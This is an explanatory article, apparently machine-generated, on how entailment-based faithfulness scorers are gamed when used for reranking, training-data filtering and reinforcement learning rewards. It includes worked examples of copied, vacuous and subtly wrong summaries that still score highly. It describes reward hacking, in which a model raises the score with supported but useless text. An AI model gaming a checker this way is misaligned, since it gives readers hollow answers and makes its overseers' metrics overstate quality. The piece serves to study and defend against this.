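# Gaming entailment-based faithfulness metrics used as training rewards and filters

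## What an entailment scorer measures, and what it leaves out

Entailment-based faithfulness metrics are automatic measures of how well a source text supports a text that a language model has written from it. Researchers use them to evaluate summarizers and question-answering systems. They also use them during development to choose between candidate outputs, to clean training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to write whatever scores highest. When outputs, training data, or models are optimized for the score in these ways, it can rise without the text becoming more reliable or useful to a reader. This is usually called gaming the metric, or reward hacking when the metric is the reward. Neither term implies that the model intends it, since training strengthens whatever raised the score.

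The metrics apply to grounded generation, the writing of text that should rest on a supplied source. Examples include summarizing an article and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and a model answers a question from them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a benchmark of factual accuracy, also includes document rewriting. A grounded text is faithful if it says only what the source supports, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows a model's summary of a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly dates the election to 2016, but the detail is unfaithful because the year appears nowhere in the article.

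Their study also shows why automatic checking looked attractive. Annotators found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of the one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote. ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, hardly tracked the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.20 at best. An entailment score reached 0.43, a moderate correlation but well above the alternatives they tried.

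### Entailment and checkers

One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. Language processing uses a looser definition than logic does. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) say in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that a text entails a hypothesis when a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Many later papers call the entailing text the premise. Entailment runs in one direction only, and the premise must support every part of the hypothesis. One of their test items is a report that an Italian digital rights group has asked the government to investigate Sony. The report does not entail that Italy's government investigates Sony, because the group has only requested an investigation.

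Korman, Mack and colleagues argue in *Defining Textual Entailment* that strict logical implication would make a poor substitute, because every text implies every tautology. A sentence about New York would entail that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas. They propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the text states. This definition excludes irrelevant tautologies but still allows uninformative truths. "John bought a novel yesterday" entails "John bought a book", and also that John bought something. Weakening a supported statement normally leaves it supported, which matters a good deal when a model is rewarded for entailment.

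Natural language inference (NLI) models predict whether one text entails another. They typically classify each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To judge faithfulness, one gives the model the source as premise and the generated text as hypothesis. A checker is any model used this way to score how well a source supports a text. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small checkers that perform about as well as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. It labels a text "supported" if the score is above 0.5 and "unsupported" otherwise. Contradiction and neutral both fall under "unsupported", so a sentence that contradicts the source gets the same verdict as one the source doesn't address.

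How much text to check at once is a practical problem. NLI datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs, whereas a source may be a long document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weak results of earlier NLI-based checking to this mismatch, and improves on them by splitting documents into sentences, scoring the pairs and combining the scores. A single sentence can also contain several facts. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence says that some airlines blame weather and labor problems, which they call beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The expert in the article disagrees about labor but agrees about weather, so the correct label is "unsupported" even though the article supports most of the sentence.

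### Two forms of the score

The simplest score is one probability for the whole text. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the document as the premise and the complete summary as the hypothesis. The reward is the logarithm of the checker's probability of entailment. One unsupported detail can sharply lower the score of an otherwise faithful summary, and the score doesn't show which detail lowered it. This is tolerable for the short summaries in that paper, but less so for an answer of several paragraphs.

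For longer answers the common choice is the share of supported sentences. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it for an answer y of n sentences and a set of retrieved passages P:

R(y) = (1/n) × (number of sentences s in y for which g(s, P) ≥ κ)

Here g(s, P) is the checker's probability that the passages P support sentence s, and κ is the threshold, set at one half. A faithfulness reward is a training signal computed this way or from the whole-text probability.

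An answer with three supported sentences out of four has R = 0.75. A model can raise R to 1 by correcting the fourth sentence or by deleting it. If it keeps the unsupported sentence and adds one copied from the passages, R rises to 4/5, or 0.8. Once every sentence is supported, R can't rise further, so an answer with one supported sentence gets the same 1.0 as an answer with ten.

### Precision without recall

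R is a kind of precision. It reflects whether the source supports what the model said, and takes no account of whether the model said the right things. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, set the two quantities side by side:

factual precision = supported claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

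Recall is harder to compute because someone has to decide what a good answer should contain. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents on the question, have a language model extract short facts from them, and have a model rate each fact for relevance and salience. Precision and recall can differ widely. For example, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2% on prompts from the LongForm dataset. The researchers gave the models only the prompts and no source documents, so these figures don't measure the gap for grounded text.

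Some evaluations measure part of what an entailment scorer leaves out. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims as well as their share, and rates helpfulness separately so that correct but irrelevant answers do not pass. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a Google DeepMind benchmark, judge models first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the user's request, then judge whether the source supports the remaining ones.

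Maynez and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that their entailment measure "can easily be gamed" because it compares a summary only with its source, and a document always entails its own first sentence. They advised evaluators to pair it with a measure that uses a reference summary, such as ROUGE. They also saw an advantage in not needing a reference. Such a score can be used wherever a system has a source and a draft. Maynez and colleagues used entailment scores to choose the best-supported of four candidate summaries for each article. Roit and colleagues used them to filter training data, dropping every example whose summary the article did not entail, which left 60% of a large news dataset. They also used entailment as a reward in reinforcement learning, as Pham and colleagues later did for longer answers.

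### Measuring how much a text copies

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) observe in *FEQA* that summarizers which copy whole sentences are largely faithful because they copy. A high entailment score therefore means little unless one also knows how much of the summary is in the model's own words.

Two standard measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, who needed to describe the style of 1.3 million news summaries. Their procedure moves through a summary from left to right and, at each position, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. Each run is a fragment, and a fragment may be a single word. Then:

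coverage = (sum of the fragment lengths) / (words in the summary)

density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) / (words in the summary)

A ten-word summary that copies one three-word fragment and one four-word fragment from the article has a coverage of 7/10, or 0.7, and a density of (3² + 4²)/10, or 2.5. Coverage measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the article. Density reflects how long the copied fragments are, and because it squares their lengths, one long quotation raises it sharply.

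Copy share, the measure in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, is the fraction of words that lie in verbatim matches of at least five words. The minimum length keeps names and stock phrases from counting as copying. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if its copy share is one half or more, and authored otherwise. The measure only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored.

### Shortcuts and checker errors

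An invented example shows how different texts can earn the same high score. Suppose a reader wants to know what a town council decided about a bridge, and why. The source has four sentences:

The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars from 1 May. Engineers had found cracks in two of its five supports in February. Repairs will cost about £4 million and take eighteen months. Pedestrians may still cross, and a free bus will run to the town centre.

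The table gives five candidate summaries. The checker's scores for each whole summary are made up but plausible. The copying measures are calculated using the definitions above, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Summary | Text | Checker's score | Coverage | Density | Copy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Drivers will lose the Harbour Street bridge from May, because two of its supports are cracked. The repair should take a year and a half. | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 0 |
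| Copied | Engineers had found cracks in two of its five supports in February. Pedestrians may still cross, and a free bus will run to the town centre. | 0.99 | 1.00 | 13.1 | 1.00 |
| Very short | A bridge will close to cars. | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Empty | The council has made a decision about the Harbour Street bridge. | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Subtly wrong | The council voted to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars after engineers found cracks in its five supports. | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 0.42 |

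If each sentence, scored separately, also clears the threshold of one half, R is 1.0 for all five summaries. The whole-summary score varies between them but ranks the good summary last, because its author rephrased and joined facts, and a checker's confidence is lower for such text than for plain repetition.

The checker is right about the copied, very short and empty summaries, because the source supports every word of them. But the copied one never mentions the council's decision and contains an "its" that refers to nothing. The very short one omits which bridge, when and why. It also has a coverage of 1.00 without copying any phrase longer than two words, which is a reason not to treat coverage alone as a sign of copying. The empty summary is an example of what Pham and colleagues call a vacuous sentence, one the checker would accept from the reader's question alone. All three texts are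 shortcuts, ways to raise the score with supported text of little use, and they score high because the goal is incomplete.

The subtly wrong summary is different because the score of 0.91 is a checker error. Engineers found cracks in two of the five supports, but the summary describes cracks in all five. Checkers can also score supported sentences too low. If this one had failed to match "eighteen months" with "a year and a half" and scored that sentence below 0.5, R for the good summary would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5.

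Shortcuts and checker errors need different remedies. A perfect checker would reject the subtly wrong summary but still give full marks to the copied, very short and empty ones. To catch those, a designer has to add something to the goal, such as a test for copying or a measure of recall. Tests for copying, length or emptiness would not catch the miscounted supports, because that sentence is in its own words, reasonably long and full of content.

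Experiments with a related kind of reward also show that a better verifier corrects wrong verdicts but does not fix gaps in the goal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt that a language model acting as verifier marks as met or unmet. They distinguish verifier failure, where the verifier credits a criterion that stronger judges reject, from limitations in the rubric's design. On medical questions, they tracked the criteria that the model had newly won credit for at each stage of training. With a weak verifier, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong verifier, judges who rated the answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training,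 although judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model. Factual correctness, relevance and conciseness also declined. Rubrics mostly reward the presence of content, so the answers tended to grow longer and more crowded with claims, whereas a precision-like score favours saying less.

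## Using a scorer to pick outputs and filter training data

A checker can improve a system's output without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is reranking, also called best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n candidate texts for the same source and the system keeps the one the checker scores highest. Developers can also run the checker on training examples and discard the ones it rejects. Both methods are easy to set up, and neither lets a model discover new high-scoring text by trial and error. But both still select for the score, so its flaws affect which texts are kept.

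### Reranking finished summaries

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, ran the first test of NLI reranking for summaries. They took news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and had an existing summarizer produce alternatives by beam search. This procedure builds a text word by word while keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial versions, the beam. They scored a summary S of n sentences against an article D as follows:

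σ(S) = (1/n) × (sum over the summary's sentences s of the highest N(d, s) for any article sentence d)

N(d, s) is the NLI model's probability that d entails s. A summary sentence needs support from only one article sentence, but every summary sentence counts towards the average.

Crowd workers then labelled five candidates for each of 200 articles, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was. For 107 of the articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect checker would always have found a correct one. The summarizer's own first choice was incorrect in 42.1% of these cases, and a random choice would have been incorrect in about half. Reranking with BERT, the strongest of the five NLI models, cut the error rate to 28.0%. InferSent and ESIM cut it only to 38.3% and 39.3%. The remaining two raised it to 45.8% and 51.4%, although the worse of them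 had scored 86.4% on a standard NLI benchmark. Even the models that helped overall sometimes replaced a correct summary with an incorrect one. ESIM did this 20 times and did the reverse 23 times.

The small gain from ESIM did not carry over to new articles. When Falke and colleagues used ESIM to choose among all 100 candidates in the beam for each of 100 articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not have the BERT model at that point, so they never tested the best reranker this way.

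One of their examples suggests that word overlap misled the NLI models. An article sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. In one candidate, the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT rated a correct alternative slightly higher. Nearly every word of the false sentence occurs in the source, and NLI models are known to rely on word overlap.

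Maynez and colleagues had more success with more varied candidates. They used summaries from four different systems, all of which annotators had already judged. Picking the summary with the highest entailment probability gave 31.5% faithful summaries, against 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with the reference, fell from 17.0 to 14.0. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores than the best one and the entailment model often picked their summaries. Fine-tuning the model on the annotators' judgments barely changed the faithful share (31.7%) but recovered some of the lost ROUGE, to 15.2. With either version of the model, more than two thirds of the chosen summaries still contained something the article did not support.

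### Why picking the highest score amplifies error

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus the checker's error, and the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, and the largest of 16 averages 1.77. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score in each case.

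| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Half of the winner's score is error because quality and error contribute equally to the differences between candidates. A checker that is right on average over all candidates therefore overstates the winner's quality on average, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. The winner's true quality grows too, so reranking is worth doing under these assumptions, but the winner's score is not a valid measure of the improvement.

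Error makes up more of the winning score when the candidates are alike. If quality varies only half as much as the checker's error, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.97, of which 0.39 is quality and 1.58 is error. Candidates from one beam often differ by only a few words, whereas summaries from four separate systems differ a good deal. This may partly explain why Maynez and colleagues saw a steadier benefit.

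The independence assumption is generous. If a checker has a systematic weakness, such as overrating false sentences that reuse the source's words, a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a bad text that scores well because of it, so quality can fall as n grows. ESIM's gain with five candidates and loss with 100 would fit this pattern, although both were small and the two experiments used different articles. What counts as error also depends on the definition of quality. If quality means usefulness to a reader, then the full marks that a checker correctly gives a copied or empty summary for faithfulness are also part of the error. Ladhak and colleagues later trained a selector to look for outputs that are faithful without being copied.

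### Moving the checker inside the search

A reranker can't help when every candidate contains the same mistake. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) gives an example in which the tennis player Venus Williams was involved in a car crash that led to a man's death. In all five candidates from ordinary beam search, Williams was the one who died.

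Their method consults the checker while the model is still writing. NLI models expect complete sentences, so the system first finishes each partial summary provisionally by always adding the most probable next word. The checker scores the completed text against the article, and the system combines this with the summarizer's own probability for the next word:

weighted probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α × entailment probability

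The result determines which partial summaries stay in the beam. Sridhar and Visser set α to 0.8 by default, which gives the checker's score most of the weight. In the Williams example, α values of 0.2 and 0.8 both produced candidates in which she was at fault or under investigation for a crash that killed a man.

The average benefit was small. Four annotators rated the faithfulness of 50 summaries from 1 to 5, and the mean rose from 3.37 with ordinary beam search to 3.48 with guidance. Sridhar and Visser report a statistically significant improvement over two other methods for reducing unsupported content, but not over ordinary beam search. On short BBC summaries, the guided outputs scored better on one variant of the SummaC checker, but on the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, scores fell on all four faithfulness metrics. Sridhar and Visser suspect that the competing methods scored better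 there because their summaries were slightly more extractive, meaning that they took more of their wording from the source.

The guided search also left some serious mistakes. In an article about a football match, a player named Charles scored the late goal that beat Atlético Madrid. The summary from ordinary beam search described a draw with a team called Charles and a goal by Cristiano Ronaldo. One guided version correctly reported a defeat, but still had Atlético losing to "Charles" and placed the match in Barcelona's stadium.

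Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, extend the idea to answers that a model writes from retrieved passages. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores branching sequences of choices and spends more effort on branches that have led to good results. At each step the language model either continues the answer or retrieves more evidence. An NLI model then supplies the reward for an answer y with L sentences:

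reward(y) = (1/L) × (sum over sentences u of the highest value, over evidence snippets e, of w₁ × P(entailment) + w₂ × P(neutral) + w₃ × P(contradiction))

The weight w₃ is strongly negative, so the search abandons branches that contradict the evidence. A simple supported-or-unsupported verdict would not single them out.

In their ablation, Xu and colleagues added the tree search to a standard retrieval system and left the rest unchanged. The precision of the answer's attributions to its evidence rose from 0.52 to 0.82, and the contradiction rate fell from 0.15 to 0.06. According to the paper, the same NLI model, RoBERTa-large-mnli, supplied the reward and computed both measures. An answer selected for a high reward from that model would therefore score well on them whether or not it had improved. Exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, is better evidence because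 the search does not optimize it. It rose from 25.8% to 31.2% on average over six datasets. The search therefore seems to have produced a real gain, though the faithfulness figures probably exaggerate its size.

### A metric without a reference is also a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that trouble of this kind is built into any metric that needs no human-written reference. A text generator can be described as a function θ(x, y) that gives a number to each possible output y for an input x, together with a procedure that looks for the output with the highest number. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also takes an input and an output and returns a number. It can therefore serve as a generator itself, and its best output is

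y* = the text y that maximizes M(x, y)

Finding y*, the output that a reference-free metric scores highest, may take too much computation to do exactly, but a system can search for an approximation while it is in use. It can't do this with a metric that compares the output with a reference, because it doesn't have the reference when it writes. If researchers rank systems by a reference-free metric, the perfect system by that ranking is the metric itself combined with a good search. Systems then compete on how well they search, and the quality of the winning text depends on the quality of the metric.

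To show that such searches work, Deutsch and colleagues optimized three metrics, none of which is an entailment model. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. COMET-QE predicts human ratings of translations. QuestEval generates questions from a document and its summary and checks whether each text contains answers to the other's questions. Using COMET-QE to rerank German-to-English translations produced a COMET-QE score of 0.478, 38% above the 0.347 of the best system in a 2019 competition. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever document sentence raised the score most. On one of two datasets, these summaries ranked among the worst by ROUGE-2. More generally, outputs with record scores on the optimized metric were often average or worse on metrics that used a reference.

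One example for Prism-src involves the German word *Kater*, which means both "tomcat" and "hangover". The translation that maximized the metric ended with the man having "only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, whereas the correct human translation, about a hangover, scored −1.6. QuestEval also rated the summaries from nearly every summarization system above the human-written ones.

These experiments measure quality with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much, and ROUGE is a weak measure of summary quality. The theoretical argument does apply to entailment scorers, and Deutsch and colleagues state that measures of a summary's faithfulness share the problem. Finding a high-scoring output for an entailment scorer takes almost no search, because any sentence copied from the source scores close to the maximum. Reranking a few samples from a good summarizer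 limits the damage, since the only texts available are ones the summarizer was already likely to write. A wider search removes some of that protection. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using faithfulness metrics, for which a reference offers no obvious benefit, to diagnose how a model behaves rather than maximizing their scores.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering uses the checker once, on the training data, whereas reranking uses it on every output. The hope is that a model trained on supported summaries will write supported summaries. The checker often rejects much of the data. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) applied a multilingual NLI model to XLSum, a collection of about a million BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages. The share of reference summaries that passed the usual threshold of 0.5 ranged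 from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, with an average of 41%. The summaries are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Some of the rejections are probably checker errors, particularly in languages for which the NLI model had no training examples.

A filter this strict can leave little training data. In Scottish Gaelic, it cut the training set from 1,313 examples to 557. Aharoni and colleagues reduced the problem by training one model on all 45 languages together. They compared this filtered model with one trained on all the data and with a third that used control tokens, described below. They saved several versions of each model during training and picked one by ROUGE score and one by the checker's score. Bilingual annotators then judged 100 summaries per language. In the table, "fully supported" is the share of summaries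 whose content the annotators could attribute entirely to the article, and "good summary" is the share they found accurate, concise and informative. Length is relative to the reference summaries.

| Training data | Version picked by | Checker's score | Fully supported | Good summary | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ROUGE | 64.4 | 44% | 37% | 0.93 |
| All | Checker | 67.8 | 47% | 40% | 0.88 |
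| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 46% | 39% | 0.89 |
| Filtered | Checker | 76.5 | 52% | 45% | 0.87 |
| Control tokens | ROUGE | 72.2 | 49% | 41% | 1.00 |
| Control tokens | Checker | 71.4 | 47% | 40% | 0.81 |

The filtered model picked by the checker did better than every other system on both human measures, by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that filtering can help readers as well as raise a score. ROUGE fell only slightly, from 33.7 for the ordinary model to 33.0.

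The checker's score nevertheless overstates how much of the gain came from filtering. Among the versions picked by ROUGE, filtering raised the checker's score by nearly 8 points but the share of fully supported summaries by only 2. The unfiltered model picked by the checker scored more than 4 points below the filtered model picked by ROUGE, but annotators rated the two about the same. A model trained only on examples that passed the checker is likely to score somewhat higher on that checker than its faithfulness warrants.

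A control experiment supports this. Aharoni and colleagues also trained a model on a random subset of the data, with as many examples in each language as had passed the filter. This model scored 69.6 on the checker, so about two thirds of the 8-point gain appeared without any selection for entailment. This may be because long training on unsupported references teaches a model to add unsupported details. The unfiltered model reached its best checker score after 3,600 training steps and its best ROUGE score only after 15,000. The annotators did not rate the random-subset model, so it is unclear how much of the human-rated improvement a smaller dataset alone would have produced. Each result also comes from a single training run.

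### Labelling or revising instead of discarding

Dropping a training example discards its good parts too. In the London mayoral example from Maynez and colleagues, the journalist's summary also includes the unsupported year, so a strict filter would remove the whole pair even though the date is correct.

The control-token method keeps every training pair and labels it. Before training, the checker judges each reference summary, and a marker at the start of the article records whether the summary is entailed. The model learns to associate each marker with a style of summary, and in use it always receives the marker for entailed ones. In the experiments of Aharoni and colleagues, the version picked by ROUGE matched the filtered model's checker score of 72.2. Annotators judged 49% of its summaries fully supported, against 46% for the filtered model, and its summaries were as long as the references.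 When the version was picked by the checker's score instead, length fell to 0.81 of the reference length and both human measures declined slightly. The best filtered model was still better overall. Aharoni and colleagues also point out that checker errors can do more harm with labelling than with filtering, because noisy examples stay in the training set.

A third option is to have a person or a model revise the reference, deleting or correcting the unsupported part, here the year, and leaving the rest for the summarizer to learn from. This keeps more data than filtering and gives a cleaner target than labelling. But the easiest way to get a sentence past a checker is to remove its specific details, so a reviser judged only by the checker could gradually produce references with little in them. A sound procedure would also need to check that the revised summary still covers the main facts.

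### What a filter favours

Even an accurate filter changes the mix of examples. Suppose the source supports each fact in a reference summary with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A summary with one fact then passes 90% of the time, and a summary with five facts passes 59% (0.9⁵). If a dataset contains equal numbers of both, one-fact summaries make up 60% of what is left after filtering. The model then trains on summaries that are, on average, shorter than the ones people wrote.

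Copied wording has a similar advantage. Falke and colleagues had people check the output of three summarizers and found errors in 8% of summaries from the one that rephrased least, against 25% and 26% for the two that rephrased more. A perfect filter would therefore keep copied summaries more often. A checker that underrates rephrased text also discards accurate paraphrases.

The measured effects are smaller than this reasoning might suggest. In the multilingual experiments, filtering reduced relative length from 0.93 to 0.89 when ROUGE was used to pick the version, and from 0.88 to 0.87 when the checker was used. Picking by the checker shortened the unfiltered model's summaries about as much as filtering did. Summaries can also be short without being more faithful, as with the control-token model, whose relative length was 0.81. The evidence on copying is only indirect. Aharoni and colleagues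 trained another model on the examples whose summaries overlapped most with their articles. If extractive training data were the main reason filtering works, this model should have scored high on entailment, but it scored 67.4, below the 69.6 of the model trained on a random subset.

### Repeated rounds of self-training

A small bias matters more if the filtering repeats. In self-training, a model writes new examples, a filter removes some of them, and the next model trains on the rest. If each model reproduces the mix of its training data exactly, the share of one-fact summaries in the invented dataset rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 78% after three and 89% after five. No single round looks drastic, and every discarded summary did contain something unsupported.

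*REFEREE* (Sclar, West and colleagues, 2022) used a system of this kind to shorten single sentences from news articles. GPT-3 wrote the first summaries. An NLI model removed those that the original sentence did not entail, and a second filter removed those that were too long. GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, was trained on the remaining summaries and then wrote the summaries for the next round. Over three rounds, the permitted length fell from 70% of the original sentence to 50% and then 30%.

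The NLI model used for filtering classified 89% of the trained model's final summaries as entailed, compared with 76% of GPT-3's when it was prompted for summaries 20% to 40% as long as the original. Without the NLI filter, the trained model's figure was 79%. On 100 examples where the competing summaries had similar lengths, human raters gave the trained model a mean faithfulness rating of 0.835 and GPT-3 a mean of 0.825, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two comparisons used different samples, so their gaps can't be subtracted, but the 13-point lead on the filtering model almost disappeared in the human ratings. The result is respectable for a model one sixteenth of GPT-3's size, but it isn't the large improvement in faithfulness that the filtering model's figures suggest.

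This experiment doesn't show how much an entailment filter alone would shorten text, because Sclar and colleagues deliberately shortened the summaries. Their automatic quality measures don't settle the question of copying either. They had no human references, so they measured each summary's overlap with the original sentence, which copying increases. In a related model trained for seven rounds to hit a requested length, they found more small fluency errors in later rounds, even with a filter meant to prevent them.

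One of their variants added a test of content, keeping a summary only if a language model given the summary assigned the article's next sentence at least about 0.0025 of the probability it assigned when given the full original. An empty summary helps little with that prediction, so the test works against the bias towards saying less. In the third round, this variant wrote slightly longer summaries (49% of the original length on average, against 46%), and the NLI model accepted 91% of them. The threshold was very lenient, so a stricter test might have had a larger effect.

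### When the checker and human raters disagree

Filtering can also improve text while its entailment score falls. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) filtered a set of BBC summaries without using entailment, keeping an example only if every name, date and number in the summary also occurred in the article. This left about 63,000 of 204,000 training examples. Most of their models first write a plan, which lists the names, dates and numbers to mention, and then write the summary. In one setup, the researchers also deleted any plan item that did not occur in the article before the model wrote the summary.

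On test articles whose reference summaries passed the same filter, training this last setup on filtered data lowered its mean entailment score from 0.650 to 0.533 but raised human ratings of its faithfulness from 4.09 to 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two other planning models showed the same disagreement to a lesser degree, while a model without plans improved on both measures. Narayan and colleagues concluded that entailment scores did not reliably indicate faithfulness for these articles. However, their human ratings covered only 50 articles per test set, and the differences between models on this set were not statistically significant. On the other test set, where the references contained items missing from the articles, entailment scores and human ratings rose together for three of the four models.

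The entity filter also could not check phrases that contain no name, date or number. In one example, Walsall football club signs the defender Luke Leahy on a two-year contract. Models trained on all the data gave him the wrong first name, and some got the length of the contract wrong. After filtering, all three models whose plans nobody had edited still invented a first name, and they replaced the contract's length with "for an undisclosed fee".

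## Entailment as a reinforcement learning reward

Reranking and filtering choose among texts that a model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Suppose a model produces one kind of empty summary once in a thousand attempts. With 16 candidates per article, a reranker could select such a summary for fewer than 2% of articles. In reinforcement learning, a single high-scoring sample makes the model more likely to write that kind of summary again, which leads to further reinforcement. Good behaviors spread in the same way, and experiments with entailment rewards have produced both good and bad ones.

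### How a reward changes a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model in training is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes texts for a batch of sources.
2. The checker scores each text, and the score serves as the reward.
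3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward it would have expected for that source. The difference is the text's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that the tokens of texts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of texts with a negative advantage less probable.

In symbols, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes text y for source x:

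change in the policy ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

The gradient is the direction of adjustment that increases the text's probability fastest. The algorithm receives only a number from the checker, so it treats a real correction and a phrasing that misleads the checker the same way if they raise the reward equally.

### The KL penalty

Most training recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

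average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the texts that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and grows as the policy gives more probability to texts that the starting model would rarely have generated. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

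The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward is r, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is the share of supported sentences and β is 0.05. Raising the reward from 0.75 to 1.0 then multiplies a text's relative probability by exp(0.25 / 0.05), or about 148. If the starting model wrote a useless but fully supported answer 100 times less often than a good answer with one unsupported sentence in four, the optimal policy would produce the useless answer more often. The penalty depends on how unusual a text is, regardless of its quality, so it discourages improvements as well as shortcuts.

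### One advantage for the whole answer

Older algorithms train a second network, the value network, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Pham and colleagues give the advantage of answer i in a group as

A(i) = (R(i) − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

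Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. In the answer with a reward of 0.5, half the sentences are supported, but the update makes all of them less likely. Everything in the top answer becomes more likely, including any copied or empty sentences. Pham and colleagues found that GRPO reinforced copied sentences almost as often as grounded ones. Standardizing also removes the size of the differences between rewards. With a graded score, rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97 would produce nearly the same advantages as the four above, so a trivial bias in the checker can drive training once all the answers score well.

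### Turning scores into preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no reward during training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, most strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the comparison with π_ref builds the KL constraint into the loss.

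DPO was designed for human preferences, but a checker can supply the labels. Pham and colleagues prefer the answer with the larger share of supported sentences. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) also avoids human labels. It uses automatic detectors to find unsupported content in a model's summary of a hospital stay and guide a revision, then treats the revision as preferred over the original.

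Because the pairs are fixed in advance, a policy trained this way can't be rewarded for new exploits it finds during training. But it still learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rest. In the invented bridge closure example, a checker would score the copied summary (0.99) above the good one (0.86), and DPO would train the model towards the copied one.

### The first entailment rewards

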